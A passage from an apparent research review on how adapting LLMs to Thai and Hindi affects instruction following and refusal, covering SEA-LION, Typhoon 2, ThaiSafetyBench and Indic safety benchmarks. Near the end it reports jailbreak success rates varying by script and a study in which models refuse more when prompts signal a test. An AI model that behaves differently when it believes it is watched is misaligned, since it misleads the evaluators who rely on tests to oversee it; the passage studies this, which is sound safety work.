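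| After merging in existing instruct models | 82.6 | 78 | 58.9 | 51.9 |
| After preference tuning | 75.8 | 68 | 64.9 | 46.8 |
| Final merge | 80.4 | 76 | 65.1 | 55.9 |

The first round of instruction tuning recovered about three-quarters of the loss on IFEval, and the second raised the score slightly above the original. Nearly 17 million instruction pairs are enough to teach the behaviour again, so the recovery does not show that the old ability had survived in a hidden form. Supervised fine-tuning had taken Tülu 3 8B to a similar level from a base model, and the Gemma version of SEA-LION reached 83.0 after the same two rounds.

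Chat quality recovered more slowly than instruction following. The Thai MT-Bench score was still 7 points below its original level when the IFEval score had recovered. Ng and colleagues write that the effects of catastrophic forgetting were still visible at this stage. They raised the MT-Bench score above its original level only by merging in three existing instruct models, including the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

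Preference tuning then improved Thai chat by another 6 points but lowered English IFEval by almost 7 and Thai instruction following by 10. The Thai instruction-following test seems to have about 100 prompts, since every score is a whole number, so its smaller differences may be chance. Finally, Ng and colleagues used the original instruct model again, this time adding the changes in their own models to it.

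The original model therefore contributed weights at two points after the language training. If the finished SEA-LION refuses harmful requests, that behaviour could have come from these merges, from preference tuning or from refusals in the instruction data. Testing refusal in the finished model alone would not show which. Testing the checkpoint from just after continued pretraining would isolate the effect of plain text, but Ng and colleagues tested that checkpoint for instruction following and not for refusal.

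### Thai models built from base checkpoints

Pipatanakul and colleagues trained the 8B version of Typhoon 2 from Meta's base model, so it never had the abilities that Meta's post-training provided. After general instruction tuning, it scored 76.4 on English IFEval and 7.6 on English MT-Bench, compared with 77.6 and 8.1 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These small gaps reflect the two models' different post-training data, though they could easily be mistaken for forgetting.

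The Typhoon 2 experiments also show that the instruction data strongly affect the result. Typhoon 2 8B scored 39.1 on GSM8K when tuned on general instructions alone and 81.0 when mathematics and code were added. The paper reports 62.4 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so someone who saw only the lower Typhoon score might have blamed the Thai text for the gap.

For the 70B version, Pipatanakul and colleagues merged their fine-tuned Typhoon model with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which raised Thai IFEval from 78.4 to 81.5 and English IFEval from 87.1 to 88.7. They used Llama's weights mainly in the early layers and kept Typhoon's in most of the later ones.

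The first Typhoon had an expanded vocabulary, but its developers dropped the expansion for Typhoon 2 because other groups had found that new tokens can lower performance. AI Singapore also kept the original tokenizer for SEA-LION v4.8, even though it splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer did.

More recent releases mix instruction data, normally used in post-training, into continued pretraining, so they can't be used to test the effect of plain text alone. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), the developers of Sailor 2 added English instruction data in the second stage of language training, after a first stage of 450 billion tokens. In the SEA-LION v4.8 mixture, Thai appears in translated sentence pairs and medical reasoning data, while Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese also have instruction data with a high sampling weight.

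The larger SEA-LION v4.8 may also have started from an instruct model. One part of *SEA-LION-v4.8* names a Nemotron 3 Super checkpoint without "Base" in its title, but the list of training settings calls it a base model. After training on 33.5 billion tokens and then new post-training, the model scored 63.4 overall on SEA-HELM, compared with 49.3 for Nemotron. Because this score was measured after post-training, it could not show a temporary loss of instruction following even if the starting checkpoint was an instruct model.

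### Tests of refusal in Thai

In *ThaiSafetyBench*, Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues (2026) come closest to a general comparison of adapted Thai models with their parents. They assembled 1,954 harmful prompts in Thai, about half translated from an English dataset and the rest specific to Thai culture, and sent them to 24 models. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each answer was harmful, and the two judges ranked the models in almost the same order. The attack success rate is the share of answers judged harmful, averaged over the two judges.

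Adapted models were sometimes safer than their parents and sometimes less safe. The models tested include SEA-LION v3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but SEA-LION was tested after all its instruction tuning and merging. Ukarapol and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the training data, such as whether developers included safety examples or filtered out harmful text. Their experiment can't separate those causes from each other or from the later post-training. They present the rates for individual models only in charts.

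Other results from the same benchmark give reason to doubt that adaptation is the main influence on safety. Larger models were generally safer than smaller ones of the same family, and harmful prompts about Thai culture drew unsafe responses more often than general ones. SeaLLMs-v3-7B, an adapted model, was about as safe as the closed commercial models. But the benchmark has no harmless prompts, so it cannot detect excessive caution.

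SCB DataX asks developers who submit an adapted model to its *ThaiSafetyBench Leaderboard* to name the model they started from, which should make such comparisons easier. The leaderboard lists an overall attack success rate of 10.99 per cent for Typhoon 2 70B, but the model's rates for the six risk areas range from 11.48 to 19.47 per cent. A weighted average of those six rates can't be below 11.48 per cent, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or cover a different set of prompts.

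Lertpiya and colleagues do print refusal rates for an adapted model beside an instruct model. They took ThaiLLM-8B, a version of the Qwen3 8B base model with further training on 63 billion Thai tokens, and averaged its weights with those of the ordinary Qwen3 8B, which has post-training. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ is the common starting point, the result is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_{\text{Qwen3}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_{\text{Thai}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

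The merged model receives only half of the changes from Qwen's post-training. A second merged model, THaLLE-0.2, also includes a version of Qwen3 fine-tuned for finance. The table gives the percentage of ThaiSafetyBench prompts that each model refused, with and without a standing instruction to behave safely. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before answering, and Lertpiya and colleagues tested it with and without this step.

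| Model | No reasoning | No reasoning, safety instruction | Reasoning | Reasoning, safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 34.6 | 85.3 | 19.7 | 81.0 |
| ThaiLLM-8B-Instruct | 26.8 | 92.4 | 27.4 | 75.3 |
| THaLLE-0.2 | 30.0 | 94.7 | 25.4 | 79.4 |

The merged Thai model refused less often than Qwen3 in two of the four settings and more often in the other two. With nearly 2,000 prompts, differences of 6 to 8 points are too large to be chance, so the effect of the merge seems to depend on how the model is used. The fall from 34.6 to 26.8 per cent may have happened because the Thai training interfered with refusal, or because half of Qwen's post-training produces fewer refusals than all of it. Merging Qwen3 8B with its base model, without any Thai training, would show how much the second cause contributes.

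The safety instruction had a much larger effect than the choice of model. It raised the Thai model's refusal rate by 66 percentage points when the model ran without reasoning, so the model could identify most of these requests as harmful even when it normally answered them. Some of that increase may be excessive caution. A low refusal rate also overstates the danger, because a model can harmlessly answer a request about a false rumour by correcting it, and this doesn't count as a refusal.

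### Hindi models and safety tests

There is less published evidence for Hindi. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025) lists OpenHathi, a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Sarvam AI, as a pre-trained model under the Llama 2 licence. It lists Airavata, which the research group AI4Bharat released in January 2024, as a model fine-tuned on Indic instructions, also under that licence. The licences suggest that both models derive from Llama 2, but the same licence covers its base and chat versions, so neither entry is evidence that a chat model lost instruction following or refusal.

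The safety training of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Mini-Hindi-4B is better documented. *Adapting Multilingual LLMs to Low-Resource Languages using Continued Pre-training and Synthetic Corpus* (2024) describes continued pretraining on Hindi and English text, including some machine-translated Hindi. The developers then trained the model on preference data, including examples that discourage toxic or harmful answers. They tested it with two public safety tools and human attackers, and described its responses as "within permissible limits". These tests followed the new safety training, so they can't show what effect the Hindi text had on the model's earlier behaviour.

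An older comparison, *PARIKSHA* (2024), measured how often Hindi models continued a prompt with toxic text. Google's Gemma and its Hindi variants consistently did worst, so the variants probably inherited much of the weakness from Gemma. The variants came from fine-tuning, and the test did not measure refusal.

In 2026, researchers have published at least three safety benchmarks that cover Indian languages, and each could support a better experiment. *IndicSafe* (2026) sorts answers into safe, unsafe, refused and ambiguous. Of 60,000 answers from ten general-purpose models in 12 languages, 50.5 per cent were safe, 18.7 per cent unsafe, 18.4 per cent refused and 12.4 per cent ambiguous. These separate labels would help to avoid the uncertainty about confused answers in the Swahili tests. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tests five open models with persuasive attacks in Hindi and three other languages.

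*IndicJR* (2026) tests 12 models in 12 South Asian languages without using a judge model. Attacks in the native script had a success rate 0.34 higher on average than the same attacks in Latin letters. A developer who trains a model on Hindi in Devanagari, its usual script, should test refusal in both Devanagari and Latin letters, because the refusal rates may be very different before training and may not change together.

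*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) gives the most direct refusal figures for a Hindi-focused model. It examines whether models behave differently when a prompt suggests that someone is testing them. When the prompt suggested real use, Sarvam-M, a later model from Sarvam AI, refused 80.4 per cent of harmful requests in Hindi and 82.4 per cent in English. The study compares Sarvam-M with two Qwen models and one Gemma model, but not with a version from before its Hindi training, so that training could have raised or lowered its refusal rates.

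Stating explicitly in the prompt that this was a test raised Sarvam-M's Hindi refusal rate by 12 points, to 92.5 per cent. The same cue raised refusal for every model in every language. The 12-point increase is larger than the average safety loss that Yamaguchi and colleagues found in OLMo 2 after full fine-tuning, so a before-and-after test in Hindi would need to present its requests the same way both times.
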